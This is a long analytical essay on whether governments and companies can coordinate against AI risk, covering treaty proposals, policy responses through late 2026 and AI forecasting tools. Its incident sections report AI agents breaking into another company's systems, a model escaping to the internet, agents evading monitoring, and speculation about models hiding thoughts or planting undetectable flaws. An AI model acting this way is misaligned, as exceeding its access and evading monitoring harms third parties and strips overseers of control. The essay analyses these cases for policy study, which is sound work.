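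Bourgon's main precedent is nuclear weapons. Many sensible people in the 1950s expected a nuclear war, and governments later negotiated treaties that helped contain the danger. He believes the television film *The Day After* did much to get Ronald Reagan to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan did find the film depressing when he saw it in 1983, but Gorbachev came to power only in 1985 and the two signed their first big arms treaty in 1987, so the film was at most one of several causes. Bourgon admits that AI is harder in some ways. Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, and the bomb offered few of the economic benefits that AI does.

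MIRI has drafted an agreement that borrows a neutral inspection agency from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared, monitored facilities from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its challenge inspections, which let one party demand to look inside a site it suspects, come from the START arms treaties. Bourgon thinks a secret giant data centre might be easier to prevent than secret uranium enrichment, because one company makes the machines that produce advanced chips and another makes nearly all the chips. Chips could report their location and stop working unless someone renewed a licence every month. The main difficulty is making them tamper-proof enough to sell to a country you don't trust.

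He expects governments to start with something smaller than a halt, such as an agreement between the United States and China not to release models with dangerous hacking abilities for anyone to download, which each could check easily. They could later announce large training runs in advance and keep count of chips, before attempting a general halt. He thinks a halt might last 10 or 20 years, because researchers will keep finding ways to train capable AI on less hardware. The plan explains in detail how to check a halt but is much vaguer about why governments would want one. He told Clearer Thinking that he has no answer to how world leaders would come to agree on the danger, and that MIRI's technical governance team of six cannot write a finished treaty.

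### Grace's case that people gave up too early

In "Let's think about slowing down AI" (December 2022), Katja Grace argued that people who feared AI had dismissed the obvious response, not building it, without serious thought. In her view, they had concluded that slowing AI would take more global coordination than was possible, and had gone back to trying to make AI safe before someone else finished building it.

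Grace replied that people often refrain from technologies that would be valuable to somebody, such as human cloning, some kinds of medical experiment, geoengineering and, in many countries, nuclear power. Rules, professional norms, public disapproval and individual refusals all helped restrain these without a world government. Even a partial slowdown would give safety researchers more time.

Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race, since, as Salamon had observed, nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. To believe that rivals are bound to race, one must assume that they don't understand this and that nobody can explain it to them. Grace thought many ordinary people found the danger easy to grasp. She was sceptical of people who helped AI companies move faster in the hope of gaining influence over safety.

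One of her points is that an inadequate civilization, though bad at making good things happen, may be quite good at preventing things. Regulators need good judgement to steer a technology well, but not to slow it down. The same kind of caution that kept fish-oil feed from infants could hold up an AI system, even if the officials understood neither the feed nor the system.

The 2013 transcript supports her main charge. Karnofsky told the meeting that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everyone was ready, and he suggested looking at historical examples. Yudkowsky had one in mind, the Foresight Institute's attempt to interest academics in the dangers of nanotechnology, which he thought had failed. But he mostly answered with his expectations about politicians, and one failed campaign is little evidence about whether governments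 can restrain a technology.

Grace's examples are not conclusive either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a widely shared taboo by editing the genes of human embryos that were later born. The taboo survived, and a court sent him to prison. But if one forbidden AI could kill everyone, restraint that holds nearly everywhere might not be enough. Bad regulation in one country could also let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. And people sometimes restrain the wrong technology. Bourgon sees the slowdown of nuclear power as a tragedy, as well as proof that governments can hold a technology back. Grace's list does show that it was unjustified to assume coordination was hopeless.

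### Karnofsky's case that a mediocre response may be enough

In "Success without dignity" (2023), Karnofsky argued that people could avoid catastrophe even if AI arrived soon, with no treaty, no great theoretical breakthrough and only moderately careful companies. He thought the risk was serious but that pessimists had no good grounds for being nearly certain of catastrophe.

In his story, developers first have to make roughly human-level AI systems safe enough to use. They might do this with fairly crude measures, such as rewarding good behaviour more accurately, testing systems in situations designed to make them misbehave, and having AI systems check each other's work. They could then run huge numbers of these systems to study alignment, improve security and monitor other projects. By the time much more powerful AI arrived, people would have far more help than they have now.

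Karnofsky had held part of this view for a decade. According to MIRI's summary of the 2013 meeting, he said that the hardest problems would be best solved later, with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that there might be no time left by then, and that an AI capable of helping much might not be safe. MIRI still gives a version of this answer and adds that training away visibly dangerous thoughts may only teach a system to hide them. Even if crude methods made 90% of an AI's research honest and useful, the other 10% could be fatal if it contained deliberate flaws that nobody could detect. The 90% might be enough if people could check the work, as they can check a mathematical proof.

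Karnofsky's argument makes institutional failure matter less, because people could make many mistakes and still survive, and it makes modest improvements more valuable. A company that tests its systems somewhat better is hardly worth helping if only an exceptional project or a halt can succeed, but in Karnofsky's scenario that testing could prevent a catastrophe. Although he doesn't show that crude methods will work, he does show that "institutions will respond badly" and "everyone will die" are separate predictions, and that inferring the second from the first requires a strong claim about alignment.

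### Does pessimism fulfil itself?

If people believe that nobody will cooperate, they may stop trying and so prove themselves right. Bourgon made a similar point in his interview with Clearer Thinking. He had noticed that many people worried about AI but were resigned to it, and he thought that the more people call a halt impossible, the more impossible it becomes. He added that the so-called doomers are the real optimists, because the people running AI companies say that racing is inevitable.

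Whether he is right depends on the kind of trap countries are in. In the first version of Miller's race described earlier, each country did better by hurrying, whatever the other did, so its expectations about the other made no difference. In the version where haste was much more dangerous, a country did better by going slowly if it thought its rival had more than a one-in-three chance of going slowly too. Two governments that both put that chance at 20% would race, and two that both put it at 50% would not, even if nothing else differed. Talk of inevitability can therefore do damage if leaders already understand the danger. If they don't, it changes little, and persuading them of the danger matters more.

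MIRI was too small to determine what any government believed about its rivals. Its pessimism more clearly affected how its own people spent their time. For about ten years they largely left outreach to others, when they could have been learning what officials find convincing. But the encouraging reception that Bourgon describes came after ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how officials would have responded in 2014.

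Distrust may also have brought more companies into the race. Someone who thinks every existing AI developer is careless has a reason to start a more careful one, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both presented their companies as safer developers of the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, and Yudkowsky never asked for more competitors. But if each new founder trusts only their own project, the number of companies grows, and competition pressures all of them to hurry.

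Warning people of a disaster can also lead them to prevent it, as when a flood warning persuades a town to build defences. MIRI's figure of over 90% applies only if governments fail to act, so it serves as a warning meant to prompt action, whereas "Death with Dignity" told readers that survival was out of reach. Researchers could compare the two messages by giving everyone the same account of the danger, then telling some people that governments will almost certainly fail and others how past treaties came about. If the first group were less willing to support a treaty or write to a politician, that would be direct evidence that this kind of pessimism discourages the action pessimists call for.

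## How governments and companies have responded to AI risk since 2023

If society is as inadequate as the pessimists believed, we would expect its institutions to respond to AI late, weakly or without enforcement, even when the people in charge know about the danger and a remedy. We would expect competent institutions to act before serious harm occurs, enforce their rules and fix the ones that don't work. Suppose a government learns that companies are hiding AI accidents, and nearly everyone agrees that a reporting law would be cheap. A competent government would pass the law within a year or so and punish violators, while an inadequate one would still be asking for voluntary reports three years later.

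Many events fit both predictions. Speeches about the dangers of AI take little effort, so good and bad governments alike will make them. Readers can learn more by asking how soon a measure followed the warning, whether it binds anyone and who would notice a breach. A government may also refuse a measure because it thinks the danger is small and the cost is high. That could be a bad mistake, but while experts still disagree about the danger, the government is not clearly ignoring what is known.

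### Early promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company in July. The episode is little evidence either way about whether society is handling AI competently. Developers may have continued because they were in a race and none would pause alone, but many thought a pause was unnecessary at that stage, and the somewhat stronger models that came next caused no catastrophe.

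In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk. It committed them to nothing, so it is weak evidence about competence. But from then on, neither governments nor companies could claim that nobody had warned them.

President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July and September 2023. In November, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test the most capable models. This is better evidence of competence than the declaration, because a government had hired people who could check the companies' claims, although the institute still depended on the companies for access.

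A US executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order about fifteen months later, on his first day back in office.

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted longer. In September 2023 the company said it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence for the pessimists, because the company had itself identified the danger and the remedy, then withdrew the remedy because of its rivals, as one would expect in James Miller's race. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the pledge. Even without it, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August 2026.

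### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but nobody could penalise them under it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These duties are evidence that governments can respond competently, because they bind American companies that sell in Europe and a public authority can enforce them. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the Commission uses its powers.

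That same summer the EU postponed another part of the Act. The duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier moved them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Missing its own deadline by sixteen months reflects badly on the EU. But these duties mainly protect people from unfair decisions and unsafe products, so the delay is weak evidence of how the EU would handle a model that escaped its developer's control.

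American states acted while Congress did not. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has passed new laws on validating AI auditors.

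All of these laws impose obligations, but the penalties can be small. California's 2025 law applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and caps the fine for a violation at $1 million. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 3%. California's fine would barely affect a decision about whether to release a profitable model, although the publicity might. The laws came early but are weak, so they give some support to both optimists and pessimists.

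### Companies that stopped their own work

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI started the large run ten days later.

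On about 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI immediately paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed training on 1 October.

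Much of this is what one would expect from a competent response. OpenAI gave up training time, looked for unexploited weaknesses, and told the makers of the affected software. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), somebody had corrected the code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but the fix went unreleased for months, until OpenAI reported the flaw.

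The September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so the August repairs had not fixed everything. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI systems, had also found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches. Nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered the pause or decided when it should end.

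The two pauses were also short, lasting eleven days and two weeks. A company can accept delays like these without falling behind its competitors, so they do not show what it would do if safety required stopping for six months while a rival caught up.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits its users set in internal tests. The decision fits Paul Christiano's 2013 argument that companies have a commercial reason to keep control of their systems. Sam Altman gave a similar explanation on television the next day. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

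Companies may have weaker commercial reasons to prevent harm when other people bear it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, and most of the harm from a break-in can fall on the organisation whose systems the agents enter. Yudkowsky's first cause of inadequacy, decision-makers who do not benefit from deciding well, therefore applies to moderate accidents even if, as Anna Salamon observed, nobody would profit from extinction.

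### The call to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way out of the race on 12 September 2026 in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Musk also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

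A company can embed evaluators on its own, much as the researcher in Yudkowsky's model needs only one willing funder. Doing so also reduces asymmetric information, because evaluators who see the systems every day can vouch for a company more credibly than its press office can. Coordinating the pace of development is much harder, since each company gains if the others slow down and it does not.

American law may make it even harder for AI companies to slow down together. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on limiting what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. A legislature could exempt safety agreements from these rules and put a regulator in charge of them. Until it does, companies that agree to slow down may have to defend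 themselves in court. The suits show that goodwill among chief executives is not enough, but they do not show that society is inadequate, since a pact among the richest AI companies really could be an excuse to keep out competitors.

### What the White House asked for

The American government relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a scheme for examining the most capable models before release, if the companies agreed. In August officials met the big AI companies to clear up confusion about how it would work. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the rules stayed secret and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. In September a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to publish them, arguing that Congress needed to see the framework to write its own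 laws (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether anyone follows a secret rulebook, though secrecy might keep some tests from people who want to evade them.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It is one page long. The companies promised to:

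- monitor their models in training and use, so that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- hire an independent outside auditor
- have an independent committee of the board review the results

Trump called the AI safety accord he signed with six tech companies "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for breaking it. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, who complained that it lets the companies "define what counts as safety". AP pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the steps the accord calls for or had promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn those steps into law "over time".

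The accord has no penalty for companies that break it, so careful and careless companies could both sign, and their signatures do not help the public tell them apart. Audits could help if the auditors publish their findings and do not depend on the companies for future contracts.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials and the companies met and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. If they meet these dates, the measures will be running four months after the signing and about six months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a government programme.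 But the programme is voluntary, and it comes three years after Biden used the same method with many of the same companies. The delay is harder to excuse because those earlier promises did not remove the need for new ones.

Two other federal efforts could have more force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation into several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC can also sue a company for deceiving the public, so a firm that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it might still be sued.

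In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter directs it to consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The reporting law described at the start of this section contains the same requirement, which the group is only considering.

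Trump does not want to restrain AI, and he has said so many times. On the day of the accord, he told an audience that he would never stifle a technology "bigger than the industrial revolution". Like Nintil's factory owner, he already has the outcome he prefers. Better coordination would not change his policy, though better evidence or an electoral defeat might.

### Congress and the voters

Congress had not passed a law on the safety of the most capable models by early December 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers in mid-September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying.

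Voters then changed the membership of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the new House, against 173 Republicans, and a Senate split 56 to 44. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Elections are slow, but they are one way a society corrects leaders who ignore what the public wants.

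It is less clear that voters want what the pessimists want. The poll combined AI and data centres in one question, and on the same day voters passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres, which need a lot of power and water. Someone may oppose a data centre because of its noise without wanting more research on alignment. Still, if Katja Grace is right that society is better at preventing things than at steering them, such voters might slow AI down without sharing the pessimists' reasons. They might also just push data centres elsewhere, and Trump suggested that companies would go overseas if the opposition continued.

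Other polls cover safety directly. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers and has long warned about AI, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules kept even if they slow development. This is the best American evidence for inadequacy in the record so far, because the federal government has not adopted a known remedy that the public supports and some of the companies have asked for.

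The main obstacles to new AI laws are the Constitution and the Senate's rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they will need eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts hearings and subpoenas early in 2027 but says many proposals may fail to become law before the 2028 election. These rules make it hard to pass good laws as well as bad ones, and they were not designed for a technology that changes every few months.

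Some narrower measures have better prospects. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. They cannot yet compel the companies to comply, but from January they will be able to issue subpoenas. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with a Republican colleague. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would override only weaker state laws and would require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not endorsed the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to study incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

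Anthropic has drafted a federal bill too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could suspend the model, and the law would override some state rules.

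This would give the government a power it lacks, and companies could not easily ignore it. But the standard of proof recreates the problem that Wei Dai described, because it would be hard to convince a judge while the safeguards still appeared to work. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale. A lower threshold would let officials act on weaker evidence, but it would also lead to more mistaken halts.

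### The United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, compares the channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. Their announcements described the plan in nearly the same words, except that one called the technology SI and the other AI.

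On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them would be useful, since each country benefits more from a good test if the other uses it too. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

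Biden and Xi's similar 2024 agreement covered only nuclear weapons, so the new one is broader. Neither provides for inspections, so a general could let software choose the targets and have an officer press a button without the other country being able to tell. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit.

The nuclear precedent gives grounds for both hope and pessimism. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. A communication channel can therefore come before real restraint, but in that case restraint took another nine years, and both sides built many more weapons in the meantime. MIRI's proposed halt would need inspections of chips and data centres, and nothing the two governments have announced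 comes close to that.

Meanwhile the United States and China kept competing. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China objected. The restriction binds companies and took effect quickly, but its purpose was to keep the American lead. It fits neither prediction, because it could make a later agreement easier, by giving Washington something to trade, or harder, by persuading Beijing that the real aim is to hold China back.

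Trump has described the AI contest much like the version of Miller's race in which coming second is worth very little. He said there would be a winner and a loser, with no "second place". When reporters asked about cooperating with China, he replied, "Why would I want to do anything?" A leader who thought haste might kill everyone would have a reason to cooperate, so Trump probably does not accept that the danger exists. The record therefore may not test Miller's claim that the two countries would race even if both understood the danger.

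### Scoring the 2013 predictions

Muehlhauser, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, and the writers he quoted in *Elites and AI* were describing the arrival of human-level AI, so some of their expectations cannot be checked yet.

| Expectation in 2013 | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will show its power before it becomes dangerous (the hopeful argument) | Right so far |
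| Leaders who see the signs will take safety measures (the hopeful argument) | Largely right about some companies, partly right about the EU and some states, mostly wrong about the US government |
| Concern will grow, and companies will want to keep control of their systems (Christiano) | Right, although control failed several times in 2026 |
| The United States and China may race even if both see the danger (Miller) | They are competing hard, but their leaders may not agree about the danger |
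| Elites will make a last-minute attempt to slow AI down (Wei Dai) | An attempt has begun, and nobody knows whether it is the last minute |

Christiano and Wei Dai both expected a rush of pauses, promises and bills like the one in 2026. If Christiano's view made such a rush 80% likely and Wei Dai's made it 90% likely, a reader who had trusted the two equally would now favour Wei Dai's view by only 53% to 47%. They disagree about whether the methods of control that people develop under pressure will work on more capable systems.

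One way to find out is to count escapes and other unauthorised actions per million hours of work for each generation of models. If Christiano is right that developers learn by practising on easier problems, the rate should fall from one generation to the next, including in the first weeks after a new model starts running. If Wei Dai is right, the rate will fall while a company repairs its current model's faults and jump when a more capable model arrives. OpenAI's two incidents show signs of both patterns, though they are far too few to show a trend. The company's August repairs did not prevent the September escape, but that escape did less harm and the company reacted in days instead of weeks. Outside evaluators would have to do the counting, since a model that had learned to hide its actions would make the rate look lower than it was.

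A company's willingness to accept a large loss would also be informative. The eleven-day pauses and the cancelled release could have come from a firm that cares about safety or from one that mainly fears lawsuits. Miller's account of the race would look much weaker if a leading company stopped for six months while a rival overtook it, or if several stopped together under rules that a regulator enforced. If the accord's signatories miss the December and January deadlines, or hire auditors who never publish a criticism, the pessimists will have a better example than any in Yudkowsky's book.

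Soares argued that warning shots would not change policy much. In the five months after July's attack on Hugging Face, several companies changed what they did, while the federal government produced a voluntary accord, a task force and an investigation, but no new statute. With a new Congress, pessimists and optimists could both state in advance how likely they think it is that, by the end of 2028, federal law will require developers to report serious incidents and, separately, that some authority will be able to stop a dangerous model. The reporting law is cheap and popular, so its failure would be strong evidence of inadequacy. The power to stop a model is the harder test, because using it would cost a company a great deal of money before anyone had been hurt.

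## Whether AI reasoning tools could close the gap

Some people who share the pessimists' low opinion of institutions hope that AI will help repair them. They want to build AI reasoning tools, which help people forecast, check claims, deliberate, plan or negotiate. A president who doubts that AI is dangerous might change his mind if an AI forecaster with an outstanding record warned him. If two governments agreed about the danger but did not trust each other, an AI inspector might let each confirm that the other was developing AI slowly.

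### Where the hope comes from

Lukas Finnveden set out much of the case in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI. "AI for epistemics" means using AI to help people reach true beliefs. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone with power wants a takeover but many powerful people underestimate how likely it is. He would cut his estimate of the risk by more than half if he expected them to hold reasonable beliefs about it.

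That figure is based on the assumption that well-informed leaders would mostly act on what they knew. Anna Salamon's observation that nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone supports this assumption. But in the first version of James Miller's race, two countries that understand the danger perfectly still hurry, so better information would not save them.

Finnveden would like AI to improve faster at understanding the world than at building new technology, a form of differential intellectual progress. He expects this to take deliberate effort. Developers can train better coding systems using tests that show within seconds whether code runs, but nobody can quickly check a forecast that releasing some technology will cause an irreversible catastrophe. He therefore suggests having AI write and resolve many ordinary forecasting questions for practice, and running experiments on which kinds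 of argument lead people to the truth when it is hard to verify.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds tools for negotiating and for verifying treaties, and argues that having a tool a few months sooner could matter a great deal. Suppose AI will be able to help a terrorist design a dangerous virus in 20 months, and a system that screens DNA orders for such viruses would normally be ready in 23. Finishing the system four months early would put it in place a month before the threat. A small group can speed up a defence without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often takes wide agreement. The article suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on threats to humanity's survival should already be focusing on such tools.

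In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit, began paying people to build AI reasoning tools. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks' work on pilot projects. The foundation then ran a competition for AI methods of organising evidence, which it describes in *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*. By October 2026 it had announced more than $200,000 in awards.

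One of its test cases was the origin of COVID-19. In 2024 two men debated the question for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that the virus had come from animals. Yet the answers from six analyses that applied Bayes' theorem to the same evidence spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Careful calculation does not produce agreement among people who start from different assumptions, so a useful tool would have to show which assumptions cause their disagreement.

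A more general argument for hope starts from the scarcity of good analysts. For most of history, nobody could have given every minister and hospital manager a team of them. As AI improves, it can do more of their work, so society's ability to become more competent grows along with the danger. One objection is that an AI able to transform a government's planning would have to plan better than people do, and that ability is much of what makes advanced AI dangerous. A forecasting system that only gives probabilities is safer than an agent that carries out plans, but developers often build both from the same model.

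In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky considered a modest version of the idea, in which GPT-4 would be used to supply scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thought this would be cool, but he expected some careless AI laboratory to destroy the world six months later anyway.

### Which tools fit which failures

Yudkowsky attributes institutional failure to asymmetric information, bad equilibria and decision-makers who do not benefit from deciding well. The proposed tools are much better suited to addressing the first two than the third.

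| Cause of failure | Tools that might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric information | Forecasters with a public record, fact-checkers, confidential auditors | Officials may not want to know |
| Bad equilibria | Negotiation, matchmaking and treaty verification | Some people prefer things as they are |
| Decision-makers who do not benefit | Automated oversight of institutions | Institutions may refuse to hand over their records |

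An official who cannot tell good advisers from bad ones can check their past predictions, but people build up such records slowly. An AI system can answer hundreds of questions in a day. If it gets 70 of the first 100 right, a forecaster with 70% accuracy is about 3,700 times as likely to produce that result as one who guesses by flipping a coin. The official still has to wait for the questions to resolve, and a system that predicts oil prices well may not be reliable on AI alignment.

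A trusted go-between could also help when the evidence is secret. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, part of a 2026 series, proposes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together. They agree on a list of questions, the auditor reads everything one of them has on file, both receive the report, and the auditor's operator deletes its copies of the files. An AI company could use this to assure a rival that it had paused training, without showing the rival its code. But the rival would have to trust the auditor's software and hardware, which makes this one of the harder proposals to build.

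Introducing the right people to each other is one of the simplest ways to escape a bad equilibrium. In Yudkowsky's model of research, the trial of an old drug needs both an altruistic researcher and an altruistic funder, who may never meet. An AI assistant that knew what each of them cared about could introduce them. The bright-room trial for winter depression came about because a shared online community made this kind of introduction.

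Verification could turn some races into stable agreements. In the first version of Miller's race, each country gets 54 if both go slowly, 70 if it hurries alone and 30 if both hurry. Suppose an inspection system has a chance *d* of catching a country that secretly hurries, early enough for its rival to start hurrying too. Cheating then brings an average of 70(1 − *d*) + 30*d*, which is less than 54 once *d* is above 40%. An inspection system that caught only half of all cheating in time could therefore deter both countries from cheating.

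Commenters on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* discuss a mathematical limit on negotiation tools, which the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. The limit applies when a buyer and a seller each know privately what something is worth to them, and nobody can be sure beforehand that a sale would benefit both. No voluntary system of bargaining can then secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy, because each side can sometimes gain by misstating how much it values the item.

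If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible system completes the sale only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. This system misses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but each of those is worth less than $25, so it still achieves 84% of the possible benefit. In practice, reputation might reduce the loss. An AI that could confirm each side's needs from confidential files might also reduce it, since the theorem assumes that this information stays secret.

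The same tools could help people coordinate against everyone else. A confidential negotiator would be useful to companies that want to fix prices, or to officers planning a coup. AI companies that used one to agree to slow development might look just like a cartel to the plaintiffs already suing them, unless a regulator could inspect the agreement.

AI reasoning tools help little when decision-makers would not benefit from acting on better information. If a hospital manager would lose money by enforcing hand-washing rules, she would still lose it after an AI system told her exactly how many infections to expect next year. Finnveden concedes in his Forethought article that political and self-serving incentives distort people's beliefs today and will not disappear by themselves.

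Automated oversight comes closest to a remedy. The *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* describe AI systems that would compare an institution's internal records with its public claims. The sketches use the example of the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Software that read the Post Office's own records might have exposed the problem much sooner. Similarly, if reliable infection figures were public, the hospital manager could lose patients, which would give her a reason to act. But the institutions with the most to hide would resist, and legislators might have to force them to open their files.

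### AI forecasters against people

Researchers have tested forecasting more thoroughly than any of the other tools. They usually measure it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

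The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on events that have not happened yet, so they cannot look up the answers. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, where lower is better. Nine months later, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no reliable difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. The best system, from Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

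If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These gaps are compatible with equal skill but don't prove it.

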